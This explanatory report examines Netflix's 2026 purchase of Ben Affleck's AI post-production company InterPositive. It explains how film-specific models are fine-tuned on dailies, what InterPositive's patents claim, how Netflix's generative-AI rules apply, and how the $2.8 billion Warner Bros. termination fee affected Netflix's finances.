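# Netflix's $587 million purchase of InterPositive and its corporate context

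## How films are finished, and how Netflix obtained technology before 2026

On 5 March 2026 Netflix announced it had bought InterPositive, a company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck that makes AI tools for film-makers. Netflix paid about $587 million in cash, according to *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million*, a summary of a federal securities filing by the aggregator SentiSense. The tools work on footage that a crew has already shot, so their value depends on the work done on a film between the shoot and the release.

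### One shot, from the set to the screen

A film might include a shot of a stuntwoman falling from a balcony. She wears a harness attached by a steel wire to a crane just outside the frame. The crew films the fall six times with two cameras and moves on, because the production pays for everyone on the set by the day.

Film crews call the raw footage shot each day the dailies. Each evening an assistant copies the camera files, matches them to the sound and roughly corrects their colour, so that the director and the editor can watch them the next morning. A two-hour film ordinarily has dozens of hours of dailies.

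Post-production is the work on a film after shooting: editing, colour, visual effects and sound. The editor, however, starts while the crew is still filming. Suppose she chooses the fourth take of the fall and uses four seconds of it. At 24 frames a second, that makes 96 pictures, and the wire is in every one. An effects artist has to paint it out and fill in whatever it was hiding, which may be brick, sky or the edge of a sleeve. Software can follow the wire from frame to frame and copy in the missing background from a "clean plate", a recording of the same view without the performer, if the crew filmed one. If the balcony stood on a soundstage, another artist cuts the falling figure out of its background and puts a street behind her, lit from the correct side. The finished shot goes back into the edit and then to a colourist, who adjusts it to match the shots around it, which the crew may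 have filmed in different light. Sound editors add the sound of the impact.

Now suppose the scene needs a two-second close-up of her hand slipping off the rail, and nobody filmed one. The editor can cut around the gap or enlarge a corner of a wide shot, which makes the image less sharp. Otherwise the production has to reshoot weeks or months later. That means calling back the performer, who may have another job or a different haircut by then, hiring a crew, rebuilding the balcony and trying to reproduce the light.

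Shooting days are usually a production's most expensive, because cast, crew, equipment and locations cost money even when no camera is running. Post-production costs less per day but lasts much longer, often many months. On effects-heavy films, a large part of that time goes into the effects, which studios mostly buy from specialist firms. In 2022 Netflix renewed its contract with one such firm, DNEG, and committed to spending at least $350 million there through 2025, according to Cartoon Brew's *Netflix To Acquire ‘The Lego Movie’ Animation Studio Animal Logic*.

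A tool that removes wires therefore saves artists hours of work, while one that could supply the missing close-up might save a day of shooting. According to Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?*, Affleck promises that InterPositive will help in both ways.

### Training a model, and training it further

Generative AI is software that learns from examples and produces new images, video, sound or text. It relies on a model, which is a set of numbers, often billions of them, that determines the output for a given input. The numbers are random at first, so the output is useless. Training is the process of adjusting the numbers.

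One common way to train a model on video is to take a clip from a huge collection and cover it with random speckle, like the static on an old television. The developers feed this clip to the model, often with a written description of the scene, and the model estimates which part is speckle. A program compares the estimate with the speckle that was added and shifts each of the model's numbers very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The process repeats millions of times with other clips. The trained model can then start from pure static and remove speckle in steps until a new video remains. A text-to-video model does this with only a written description to guide it, without footage from a shoot.

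Such a model fills a gap in a brick wall with plausible brick, which is often not good enough for a film. The general collection has no images of the actual wall behind the stuntwoman, filmed through a particular lens under the cinematographer's lighting, and the audience will see that wall again three seconds later in the next shot.

The usual remedy is further training, called fine-tuning. Developers start with the numbers the first training produced and repeat the procedure on far fewer clips, such as the dailies of one film, making smaller adjustments. Often they leave the original numbers unchanged and train only a small set of added ones. The model largely retains what it learned earlier about how cloth folds or shadows fall, and it also learns the look of the film's sets, costumes and lenses. Because most of the learning has already happened, hours of footage can be enough, and the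 computing costs a small fraction of what it did the first time.

If the method uses too few clips or too many training rounds, the model begins to reproduce the footage it trained on instead of producing anything new in the same style, or its general abilities get worse.

A film-specific model is a model trained further on one production's footage, for use on that production. Only someone with access to the dailies can make one, and only after a crew has shot some footage. Netflix has that access for a large share of the world's new films and series.

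### A company that preferred to build

Netflix had revenue of $45.2 billion in 2025, up 16% from 2024, and an operating profit of $13.3 billion, according to its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It had more than 325 million paid memberships. It spent $17.1 billion making and licensing films and series, up from $16.2 billion in 2024. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) gives a projection of up to $20 billion for 2026. Netflix spent $3.4 billion in 2025 on technology and development, the accounting category that covers most of its engineers, or about a fifth of what it spent on content.

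On those figures, a saving of 1% on content would be worth roughly $170 million a year. Post-production tools cannot reduce all of that spending, because it includes licence fees for work that other companies finished long ago. In the same letter, for example, Netflix told shareholders that it had licensed about 20 shows from Paramount, including *King of Queens*.

Netflix built much of the technology behind its service itself. Its best-known engineering project is Open Connect, a delivery network that stores copies of films on servers close to viewers, so that the video does not have to cross the whole internet each time someone presses play. In the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026), Netflix still listed that network and its personal recommendation system as the foundations of its technical reputation. Ted Sarandos, one of its two chief executives, described this approach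 in October 2025: "We have been more builders than buyers," as quoted in Barrett Media's *Netflix CEO Ted Sarandos Says Company Is Not Interested in Owning Legacy* (2025).

Netflix's accounts support his remark for the years just before the InterPositive deal. The company spent nothing on acquisitions in 2024 and $17 million in 2025, when it also spent $9.1 billion buying back its own shares. But within two months of his remark, it had agreed to buy the Warner Bros. studios and HBO, a deal that collapsed in February 2026.

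Netflix had also begun to treat generative AI as a competitive matter. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed that January, it warned investors that its results could suffer if rivals used the technology more effectively. Companies list many remote dangers in the risk section of an annual report, so the warning is weak evidence that Netflix was alarmed.

### What Netflix had bought before

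Netflix's largest earlier purchase with a reported price was the Roald Dahl Story Company, which it bought in September 2021. The company manages the rights to *Matilda*, *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and Dahl's other books. Netflix did not disclose the terms, but Axios' *Netflix acquires Roald Dahl Story Company* (2021) said the deal was likely one of its largest content acquisitions. The Bookseller's *Netflix buys Roald Dahl Story Company* reports that Sky News put the price at upwards of £500 million. Subscription Insider's *Netflix Buys Roald Dahl Story Company for $686 Million*, which cites the Financial Times, gives the dollar equivalent of £500 million at the exchange rate of the time. "About $700 million" is therefore a rounded press estimate converted from pounds.

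Netflix had earlier made a deal of the same type when it bought Millarworld, the comic-book company of the Scottish writer Mark Millar. What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Acquired The Roald Dahl Story Company* calls that deal arguably Netflix's first major acquisition, and mentions smaller purchases of game companies, animation studios and effects houses.

Netflix's purchases of effects and animation studios are closer to the InterPositive deal, since Netflix bought them for what they could do. Scanline VFX, which it acquired in November 2021, was founded in 1989 and had offices in seven cities, from Vancouver to Seoul. It had already worked on *Stranger Things* and other Netflix titles, according to What's on Netflix's *Every Major Acquisition In Netflix’s History*. In July 2022, Netflix (2022) announced that it would also buy Animal Logic, the Sydney animation studio behind *Happy Feet* and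 the *Lego* films, to support its own animated features. Neither company revealed a price at the time.

Both purchases gave Netflix experienced artists and working production lines, and Animal Logic alone had been finishing films for more than 30 years. InterPositive had a staff of 16 (Roseveare, *Netflix acquires Affleck's InterPositive*, 2026), yet Bloomberg Government's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reports that the purchase was among the biggest Netflix had ever made. Netflix's earlier purchases offer little guidance on what such a company should cost.

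### Generative AI at Netflix before March 2026

Netflix was using generative AI before it bought InterPositive. An in-house team worked with the creators of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series released on 30 April 2025, to make a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires with AI tools. Shibu (2025), in *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*, reported that it was the first AI-generated footage in a Netflix show. TVBEurope's *Netflix leadership discusses TF1 deal* quotes Sarandos telling investors that July that the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects work. He added that conventional effects would have been too expensive for the show's budget.

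Both claims rest on a comparison with a job that nobody did. Netflix gave no hours or dollar figures, and the claim about speed covers a single sequence. If the producers could not have afforded the collapse by ordinary means, they would have written around it, so AI gave them an extra shot for their money rather than a saving. That fits what Sarandos said on the same call, that AI would help creators make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

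The opening flashback of *Happy Gilmore 2* also used AI that year to make actors look younger, and the producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* used it to sketch out scenes before filming, according to Cartoon Brew. Netflix also merged Scanline with Eyeline, its other in-house effects unit, and put its effects work under the Eyeline name. In January 2026, six weeks before the InterPositive deal, the company described its uses of AI to shareholders. It specified advertising tools, subtitles and the promotion of titles to members, but mentioned support for creative teams only in general terms.

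Many of the people who make films for Netflix disliked the technology. AI had been a central issue in the Hollywood strikes of 2023, and Guillermo del Toro, while promoting the *Frankenstein* he had directed for Netflix, said he would "rather die" than use generative AI, as Fortune recalls. In August 2025 Netflix published rules for its production partners. They have to tell the company about any use they intend, and then check it against five conditions, which Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025) sets out:

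- The output does not copy recognisable features of material the production does not own, or infringe copyright.
- The tools do not store the production's data, reuse it or train on it.
- The tools run in a secured business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and will not appear in the finished work.
- Nobody uses AI to replace or create a performance, or to do work that a union agreement covers, without consent.

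A partner who can confirm all five will probably only need to keep Netflix informed. Anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them has to ask for guidance first, as do outside vendors who build their own AI workflows, as TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* explains. Some uses always need written approval, including AI material in the final deliverables and the use of performers' likenesses, personal data or other people's intellectual property, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.

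The collapsing building in *El Eternauta* would have failed the fourth condition, so the rules allow such work but leave the decision to Netflix. A film-specific model fails two conditions by design, since it trains on the production's footage and its output is meant for the finished film. Netflix seems to have written the condition on data to stop suppliers from keeping one production's material to improve a product for everyone else, but the wording also covers a model trained for a single film. A producer who wanted an outside company to train a model on the dailies of a Netflix series would have needed the studio's written consent and would have had to give that company hours of unreleased footage.

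## 2022 to early 2026: InterPositive and how its tools work

InterPositive trains models on the unreleased footage of a film in production, a kind of work that Netflix's rules of August 2025 restrict. Ben Affleck founded the company in 2022 and kept it secret until he sold it to Netflix four years later.

### Founding, secrecy and money

Affleck has told the story of InterPositive's founding several times, with different emphases. In *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, the statement Netflix published with the sale, his complaint was technical. He had watched AI arrive in film production in 2022 and thought the models ignored much of what a cinematographer works with, such as lens distortion or the way light changes across a scene.

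Affleck gave a more emotional account of the start at Bloomberg's Screentime conference in Los Angeles on 30 September 2026, which Cheng (2026) covered in *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition*. He said that when he first saw what AI could do, he phoned Matt Damon and told him they should make as many films as possible in the next few years, because "we're finished". The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) also quotes his worry that most models had trained on the work of people he knew. That made him uncomfortable, and he thought it was "not really a viable business".

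Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises what he said on a GQ podcast in October. He had learned to program in Python (badly, he said) and had used his fame to visit Google and OpenAI and question their engineers. He concluded that the people developing video models had no experience of making films.

All these accounts date from the sale or later, when Affleck had good reason to stress ethics and craft. A patent application he filed in 2024 puts much more weight on cutting costs.

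Affleck incorporated the company as Fin Bone LLC and never mentioned it in public, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking startup* (2026). At a CNBC conference in November 2024, he said that AI "cannot write you Shakespeare" and that he would not like to be in the visual effects business, because work that used to cost a lot would soon cost much less. He did not mention that his own company was working on making visual effects cheaper and had a provisional patent application dating from June.

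Despite the secrecy, anyone who searched the patent register in the winter of 2025–26 could have connected Affleck to InterPositive. In December 2025 the US patent office granted InterPositive, LLC a patent that named the inventor as Benjamin Geza Affleck-Boldt, Affleck's legal name. Follows (2026) went through all 68 pages of the patent in *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company*.

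The company's 16 employees were engineers, researchers and creative staff. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) put the number at about a dozen. Celebrity Net Worth reported that many employees with LinkedIn profiles seemed to have joined within the previous year. If so, a smaller group did the early work, though LinkedIn is incomplete evidence about a company that operated in secret.

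RedBird Capital Partners, an investment firm, originally backed InterPositive, according to Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix*. No Film School's *Ben Affleck's $600M Bet on AI* calls RedBird a co-founder. Affleck said on the podcast that he had looked for outside finance and was not the only owner. None of these sources gives the sum invested or the size of anyone's stake, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Netflix's payment went to Affleck.

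### Eight months on a soundstage

Affleck filmed his own training material to avoid relying on other people's work. He told the podcast that he shot for about eight months with many cameras and used a second company to build the dataset. The footage shows human actors on a secure soundstage, according to a Deadline report quoted by FutureParty. Affleck says he reproduced the conditions of a full production.

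On a soundstage, a crew controls everything in the picture. They can film the same action, such as an actor crossing a room and sitting down, with a wide lens and then a long one, or with a lamp on the left and then on the right, and record every setting. From two clips that differ only in the lamp's position, a model can learn how that position changes the look of a face. Clips from the internet rarely come in such pairs, and usually nobody has recorded which lens was used.

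InterPositive has not published a description of its shoot, but its patent filings suggest a design of this sort. One application is available through Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026), which reproduces patent office correspondence. In the application, Affleck claims a method of training models on footage together with records of the camera settings, composition and lighting. The method systematically varies these factors so that a model can learn the effect of each. It also uses Lidar, a laser scanner, to record distances that a flat picture shows only indirectly, such as how far an actor stood from a wall. The software generates artificial examples from all these records, and the developers add them to the real footage for training.

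Someone also has to label the footage, and labelling months of it by hand would take very long. The patent that Follows read covers software for this job, a "captioner" model. Most vision software identifies objects and actions, such as a dog or a man driving a car. The captioner identifies how the crew filmed them:

- the focal length of the lens, which sets how wide the view is and how close the background seems
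- the movement and angle of the camera
- the depth of field, or how much of the picture is sharp
- occlusion, where one object hides part of another
- parallax, the way near objects slide past distant ones when the camera moves

To train the software, developers split clips into single frames and attach the correct labels to each one. Follows thought that the patent supported Affleck's claim to be helping film-makers, and doubted that many would object to software that describes their shots. That is fair, but developers also need clips with labels like these to train a model that makes new shots on request.

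A patent shows what an inventor wanted to protect, which may differ from what the company built. *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings*, a blog post by the video production company Beverly Boy, lists 14 filings, made up of three granted US patents and 11 international applications. The list is incomplete, since the patent office's letter cites a fourth granted patent, on the use of Lidar in training.

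By May 2026, when Netflix already owned the patent application that combines Lidar with artificial examples and dailies, the examiner had issued a "final" rejection. An applicant still has ways to continue after such a rejection. The examiner called the core method obvious given two older documents. One describes editing software that learns from the work of expert editors. The other, a text on visual effects, explains that effects crews already record lens settings and lighting on set and scan the set with Lidar. InterPositive's raw materials were therefore already common in effects work.

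### Someone else's base model

In the Netflix statement, Affleck describes the next step as "our first model", trained to understand "visual logic and editorial consistency". Roughly, this means how film-makers compose and light shots, and what has to stay the same when an editor cuts from one to the next. For example, if an actor holds a glass in her left hand in the wide shot, it should still be there in the close-up.

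"Our first model" apparently refers to models that other people had trained and InterPositive trained further on the soundstage footage, not to one it built from nothing. Affleck said on the podcast that his dataset served as last-stage training for open models, to make them perform separate, specific tasks. An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. (Europa Press printed Affleck's words in Spanish, so the English may have differed slightly.)

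That makes technical sense, since eight months of filming produces very little footage compared with the collections used to train general video models. Affleck's phrase "deliberately smaller datasets and models" also fits a company that relied on others for most of the training.

It is harder to reconcile with Affleck's statement to The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI in* (2026), that he would not use anything that "trains on or has learned from any work that is copywritten". He gave this as his reason for creating the dataset. But further training adds to what a model has already learned without erasing it, so if the open models had trained on his colleagues' films, InterPositive's models had learned from those films too.

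Affleck has not said which open models he meant. Developers of open video models have generally trained them on huge collections of video and rarely list the contents. Still, both of his statements could be true, because some developers use only licensed material, and some open models do simpler tasks, such as tracing the outline of an object, where style matters little. Until he or Netflix names the models, his word is the only evidence that the tools take nothing from other film-makers.

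### From the dailies to a corrected shot

The last stage of training is specific to each production. In the video Netflix released with the announcement, Affleck explained that film-makers build their own model from scenes they have already shot, according to Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the tool "learns as it goes", and in the rejected application Affleck also claims a method of updating the model with feedback from the production.

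InterPositive has not published its procedure in detail, so the example below combines Affleck's description and his patents with the standard way of filling in part of a video. It returns to the stuntwoman's fall. The production has 12 recordings of the fall (six takes on two cameras), along with everything else it shot on that set.

1. The production uploads its dailies, and the captioner labels each clip with the lens, the camera movement and so on.
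2. The software trains InterPositive's model further on these clips. The soundstage footage taught it how lenses and light behave in general. Now it learns this costume and this brick wall, including patches of the wall that the wire covers in one take but not in another.
3. An effects artist opens the four seconds that the editor chose and marks the wire.
4. The software covers the marked strip with random speckle in all 96 frames and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The model removes the speckle in steps, guided by the surrounding picture and by the frames before and after.
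5. The artist plays the result. If the bricks shimmer or the edge of a sleeve has gone soft, she runs the model again or repairs the fault by hand before the shot goes back into the edit.

The artist is still part of this process, and how much time she saves depends mostly on how often she has to reject the model's output in the fifth step. Training a model for one wire would also be wasteful. The expense makes more sense if the same model is then used for hundreds of shots in the same production, which is more likely on a long series than on a small drama.

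### How much the model has to make up

In the video, Affleck lists tasks ranging from removing wires to supplying "a shot you missed". Other reports add smaller jobs, such as adjusting colours and, according to The Ankler, fixing continuity errors. The tasks differ greatly in how much of the finished picture comes from a camera.

A wire is near one end of the scale. A wire 12 pixels wide and 1,500 long covers about 0.2% of a frame in 4K, a common format for finished films. Over 96 frames, the model has to make up about 1.7 million of nearly 800 million pixels. Other takes often show what belongs there.

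Relighting changes far more of the picture, perhaps nearly every pixel, although the people and objects stay where they were. A production might need to match a scene shot late in the afternoon to one shot at noon. A colourist can warm the image or brighten one side of a face, but the shadows stay in place. To move them, a model has to estimate the shape of everything in the shot and the direction of the original light, then replace the effect of that light with the effect of another. The soundstage pairs and the Lidar measurements ought to help most with this task.

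Effects artists have for decades replaced the background behind a performer while leaving her as the camera recorded her. The difficult parts are loose hair, the blur around a moving arm and the light that the old background cast on her skin. The new background also has to go out of focus as it would have through the real lens, and shift correctly when the camera moves. Artists often struggle to make the layers match, and The Next Web presents a consistent match as one of InterPositive's selling points.

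Reframing a shot by cropping it requires little more than sharpening the enlarged picture. Widening the shot requires filling in what was just outside the frame, which the production may have in other footage. Moving the viewpoint half a metre to the left reveals surfaces that were hidden in the original shot, such as the far side of a face or the wall behind a lamp. Affleck has not specified which of these kinds of reframing InterPositive's tools can do.

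A missing shot, such as the close-up of the stuntwoman's hand slipping off the rail, needs the most generated imagery. The dailies show the hand, the rail and the light, but only from a distance or from other angles. The model would have to generate all 48 frames of the two-second shot, or about 400 million pixels. That is more than 200 times as many as it would generate for the wire shot, which lasts twice as long.

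### "Not about text-prompting"

In Netflix's video, Affleck contrasted InterPositive with text-to-video models such as OpenAI's Sora: "It's not about text-prompting or generating something from nothing."

One important difference is that a film-specific model takes the look of the actors and the set from the dailies, while someone using a text-to-video model has to describe the shot in words. *Video Production with Generative AI* argues that this requires knowing the basics of cinematography. Even a skilled description leaves most of the picture open, so the actor's face or the furniture may change when the user asks for the same shot from another angle. Keeping characters consistent and movement continuous was a central concern of *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey with a contributor from Netflix.

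Affleck's own filings weaken the contrast, since he had evidently thought about text prompts. The rejected application includes an interface through which users "specify video characteristics using metadata language", and the software then generates video to fit. Typing "85mm, low angle, slow push in" is also text prompting, in a cinematographer's vocabulary. According to Beverly Boy, the filings also describe a consumer app with filters such as "Classic 70's mob movie" for home videos. Netflix may have no interest in either idea, and the finished tools may work entirely with sliders and brushes.

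InterPositive's tools are generative AI in the ordinary sense, at least when they create a missing close-up, because no camera took any of its frames. Whether the output contains such pictures is a more useful test than whether a tool makes "something from nothing". InterPositive's tools start from dailies, but a text-to-video model also starts from existing material, the data it was trained on. The Next Web wrote that the tool works on dailies "rather than generating imagery from scratch", but its next paragraph listed recovering a missed shot among the tool's uses.

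Affleck also says that the models concentrate on film-making techniques "rather than performances". That description fits removing a wire, but supplying the close-up of the hand affects the performance, because the stuntwoman never made that movement for a camera at that distance. If the missing shot were of her face, the model would have to invent an expression for her. Affleck says that InterPositive built in restraints to protect "creative intent". These might block such a request, but he has not explained what they are.

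The 2024 patent filing, which Deadline obtained, is hard to reconcile with this promise. According to Moneywise, Affleck projected savings there of about 50% on visual effects, 40% on set dressing and 70% on background actors and stand-ins. A production that saves 70% on extras has hired far fewer of them, so it would have to generate the rest of any crowd. Affleck's total projected saving is $7 million, or 22%, on an example budget of $32.1 million for crew, sets, effects and other costs outside the leading creative roles. These are an inventor's projections for a hypothetical film, so they are better evidence of what Affleck thought he could sell in 2024 than of what the tools can do. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* points out that the filing also proposes recruiting "ambassadors" to make directors comfortable with AI.

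Others were taking a similar approach. The 2025 survey described growing use of real footage combined with generated elements, and TechYes (2026) reports that more AI firms are starting to build models that customers can train further for each project.

### What outsiders could not measure

Bloomberg reported that at least one director outside the company, David Fincher, had used the tools before the sale, on a forthcoming film with Brad Pitt. According to Futurism's *Someone Get Matt Damon on the Phone*, the film is almost certainly *The Adventures of Cliff Booth*. Fincher has a reputation for being exacting about images, so his interest is some evidence in the tools' favor. But neither Futurism nor Moneywise, which both repeat the report, gives the number of shots or the tasks involved, and Fincher may have tried the tools without keeping the results.

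Affleck has been no more specific about his own work. At Screentime he said he had used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, the film he directed for Netflix, but he would not point them out. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) reports that he compared himself to a magician who would spoil the show by revealing the hidden rabbit. This is reasonable for a director, but it means viewers cannot judge the tools by watching the film, because they will notice only the corrections that went wrong, and a careful production will have removed most of those.

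A proper test would give the same shots to artists using ordinary effects software and to artists using InterPositive's tools, then count the hours each group spent, including time on rejected versions. No outsider has been able to run one. People outside Netflix also can't tell how much the eight months of filming contributed, since a rival studio could train an open model on its own dailies without InterPositive. Measuring what the soundstage footage adds would require correcting the same shots using models trained with and without it.

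## December 2025 to February 2026: the failed Warner Bros. bid and the $2.8 billion fee

In the winter of 2025–26, Netflix publicly tried to buy Warner Bros. while InterPositive, Affleck's company, was still a secret. Paramount outbid Netflix, which received the $2.8 billion termination fee that its merger agreement had set in case Warner left for another buyer. Netflix announced the InterPositive purchase six days after that agreement ended. Netflix's accounts contain little evidence that Paramount's money paid for InterPositive, although the timing suggests it.

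### The contest for Warner

Warner Bros. Discovery ("Warner") owned the Warner Bros. film and television studios, HBO, the HBO Max streaming service, and cable networks such as CNN. In 2025 it said it was open to selling all or part of the business. Netflix, Comcast and CBS's owner, Paramount Skydance, made bids. Paramount accused Warner of unfairly favouring Netflix in the talks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Netflix to acquire key Warner Bros. assets in blockbuster $72B deal* (2025).

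Netflix signed a merger agreement with Warner on 4 December 2025 and announced it the next day. It wanted only the studios and the streaming business. Warner was to move its cable networks into a separate company, Discovery Global, and give that company's shares to Warner shareholders. Netflix would then pay them $27.75 for each Warner share, made up of $23.25 in cash and $4.50 in Netflix stock, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton's page *Warner Bros. Discovery in the $82.7 billion acquisition of Warner Bros*. In its announcement, Netflix (2025) put the total at $72.0 billion, or $82.7 billion including debt.

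On 8 December Paramount bypassed Warner's directors and offered shareholders $30 a share in cash for the whole company, including its cable networks. The AP reporter Grantham-Philips (2026) recalls in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* that Paramount complained Warner's management had "never engaged meaningfully" with its earlier offers. Warner's board told shareholders to reject the new offer too, and Netflix (2025) welcomed that advice in a press release on 17 December.

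On 19 January 2026, Netflix amended the agreement to pay the full $27.75 per share in cash. The price stayed the same, but the value of Netflix's payment to Warner's shareholders would no longer depend on its stock price when the deal closed.

Paramount kept bidding. Its last offer, which Kay (2026), in *Netflix signals end of Warner Bros pursuit after Paramount's latest bid*, counts as its ninth, dates from 24 February. World Screen's *Netflix Declines to Raise Offer for Warner Bros. Acquisition* gives the terms:

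- $31 a share in cash
- a "ticking fee" of $0.25 a share for each quarter after 30 September in which the deal had not closed
- a payment of $7 billion if the deal failed for regulatory reasons
- payment of the $2.8 billion that Warner would owe Netflix for leaving

Warner's board declared this offer superior on 26 February.

Netflix's deal would have given Warner shareholders $27.75 a share and let them keep a stake in the cable networks, while Paramount offered $31 a share for the whole company. Netflix's offer was therefore worth more on paper if the cable stake was worth over $3.25 a share. The board evidently thought the stake was worth less, or preferred cash to shares in a cable company that had not yet been created.

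### Why Netflix stopped

Warner gave Netflix four business days to make a better offer. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix declined in less than two hours, which suggests that it had set its limit before the notice arrived.

In Netflix's statement that day (Netflix, 2026), Sarandos and his co-chief executive, Greg Peters, said the deal was "no longer financially attractive" at the price needed to match Paramount. They described Warner as "a 'nice to have' at the right price" and said their own deal had a clear path to regulatory approval, a claim nobody can now test.

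At $27.75 a share, $72.0 billion would have bought about 2.6 billion Warner shares. To match Paramount, Netflix would have had to add at most $3.25 a share, or about $8.4 billion, and less if the cable stake had any value. If it had won, it would also have given up the $2.8 billion fee. Staying in the bidding would therefore have cost Netflix up to about $11 billion before tax, counting both the higher price and the lost fee.

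The $2.8 billion fee gave Netflix a well-paid alternative to buying Warner, so walking away was a little less impressive than "disciplined", Sarandos and Peters's word for themselves, suggests. None of this shows that Warner was a bad buy at $31 a share.

### How the fee worked

When a listed company agrees to sell itself, its directors usually keep the right to accept a better offer before the sale closes. The first bidder therefore risks losing the deal after it has paid lawyers, arranged loans and shown rivals what price they have to beat. A termination fee compensates the first bidder if the seller accepts another offer. It also discourages rivals, because whoever buys the company ends up bearing the cost.

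Warner triggered the fee on 27 February, the day after Netflix refused to raise its offer, by ending their agreement in order to sign with Paramount. Paramount paid the $2.8 billion on Warner's behalf at the same time. These details come from Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission for January to March, so the sum no longer rests on press reports.

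Paramount would have borne the cost even if Warner had paid the fee, because it would then have bought a company with $2.8 billion less cash. The fee came to about $1.08 for each Warner share, which raised the real cost of Paramount's offer from $31 to about $32 a share. But Paramount took a risk by paying in February, because it did not own Warner until October.

For Netflix, $2.8 billion was about seven weeks of content spending at the $20 billion it planned for 2026.

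### What the fee did to Netflix's results

Netflix recorded the fee under "interest and other income", which is not included in operating income, the profit from running the service. Operating income rose 18% from a year earlier to $3.96 billion. Interest and other income rose from $51 million to $2.85 billion, and net income rose 83% to $5.28 billion.

Earnings per share were $1.23, above the $0.76 that Netflix had forecast. In its April letter to shareholders, Netflix attributed the difference to the fee and to higher-than-projected operating income, but the fee accounts for more than the whole difference. Without it, net income would have been $3.0 to $3.1 billion, or about 70 to 71 cents a share, whether the fee is taxed at Netflix's effective rate for the quarter (19%) or the US federal rate (21%). That is slightly more than Netflix earned a year earlier but less than it had forecast,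 partly because the bid added costs.

The largest cost that Netflix identifies is about $85 million for cancelling the loans it had arranged to buy Warner. It had not borrowed any of the money, but lenders charge for committing to lend it. Netflix calls these expenses "not material" in a note elsewhere in the same report, which is fair for a company of its size. Spending on outside firms also rose by $88 million from a year earlier, mainly because of legal fees and transaction costs, including an unspecified amount for the Warner bid.

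| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee received | $2,800 million |
| Tax on the fee, at 19% to 21% | $530 million to $590 million |
| Cancelled loans | about $85 million |
| Lawyers, advisers and other outside costs | part of an $88 million increase |
| Left for Netflix | roughly $2.0 billion to $2.1 billion |

The table covers only January to March. Netflix probably also paid some of the loan costs in December, because its interest expense for the quarter ending that month was $234 million, while interest on its existing bonds was only $176 million the next quarter. Including the difference would lower the total by less than $60 million.

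The fee had a bigger effect on the cash figures, because Netflix counted it as cash from operations but not as operating income. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, rose from $2.7 billion to $5.1 billion. Without the fee, it would have fallen to about $2.3 billion. Netflix spent more on content that quarter and paid $729 million in Brazil over taxes from earlier years.

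Netflix also raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast from $11 billion to about $12.5 billion, citing the after-tax fee as the main reason. The $1.5 billion increase is less than the roughly $2.2 billion of the fee that should remain after tax, and Netflix did not explain the difference. The Brazilian payment is about the right size to account for the difference, but Netflix may have already included it in the earlier forecast.

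### Did the fee pay for InterPositive?

InterPositive cost about $587 million, equal to 21% of the fee, or a little over a quarter of what was left after tax and costs. The fee was more than enough to cover the purchase, but that does not mean Netflix needed the fee to pay for it.

Netflix had about $9.0 billion in cash at the end of 2025, roughly 15 times the price of InterPositive. It could also borrow up to $3 billion under an unused credit agreement. Even without the fee, it generated nearly four times the purchase price in free cash flow between January and March 2026.

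Netflix had $12.3 billion in cash on 31 March. Without the $2.8 billion fee it would have had about $9.5 billion, still more than at the start of the year, even after buying InterPositive and $1.3 billion of its own shares. In that sense Netflix had not yet spent the fee, although it probably still owed much of the tax on it.

If the fee has to be matched with a particular use, share buybacks are a better candidate than the InterPositive purchase. Netflix bought none of its shares in January or February, while the Warner deal was pending. When it declined to raise its offer, it announced in the same statement that it would resume buybacks. In March it bought 13.5 million shares at an average of $94.14, spending more than twice what it paid for InterPositive. In April it told shareholders that its cash balance was unusually high because of the pause in buybacks and the fee.

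The claim is stronger if it is about the end of the bid rather than the fee. While Netflix expected to pay $72 billion in cash for Warner, the $9.0 billion was not really spare. The termination on 27 February freed that money and made the planned borrowing unnecessary, which mattered far more to Netflix's finances than the extra $2.8 billion. This could have made its managers more willing to pay a high price for a small company. But $587 million is only 0.8% of $72 billion, and a company that could finance Warner could have found the additional money anyway.

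### When the talks began

If Netflix and Affleck were already negotiating in January, Netflix wanted InterPositive before it had any reason to expect the fee. Neither the quarterly report nor the April letter gives a start date for the talks.

Indirect evidence suggests that work on the purchase began before 27 February. Even when a company has only 16 people, a buyer's lawyers have to check who owns the patents and whether employees have signed over their inventions. Netflix's lawyers also had to establish what rights InterPositive had to its soundstage footage and to the open models it had built on. The two sides had to agree on the price and on jobs for the staff. Netflix also had a written statement from Affleck and a finished video ready for the announcement. All this could be done in six days, but that would be remarkably fast, and nothing about the purchase explains the hurry.

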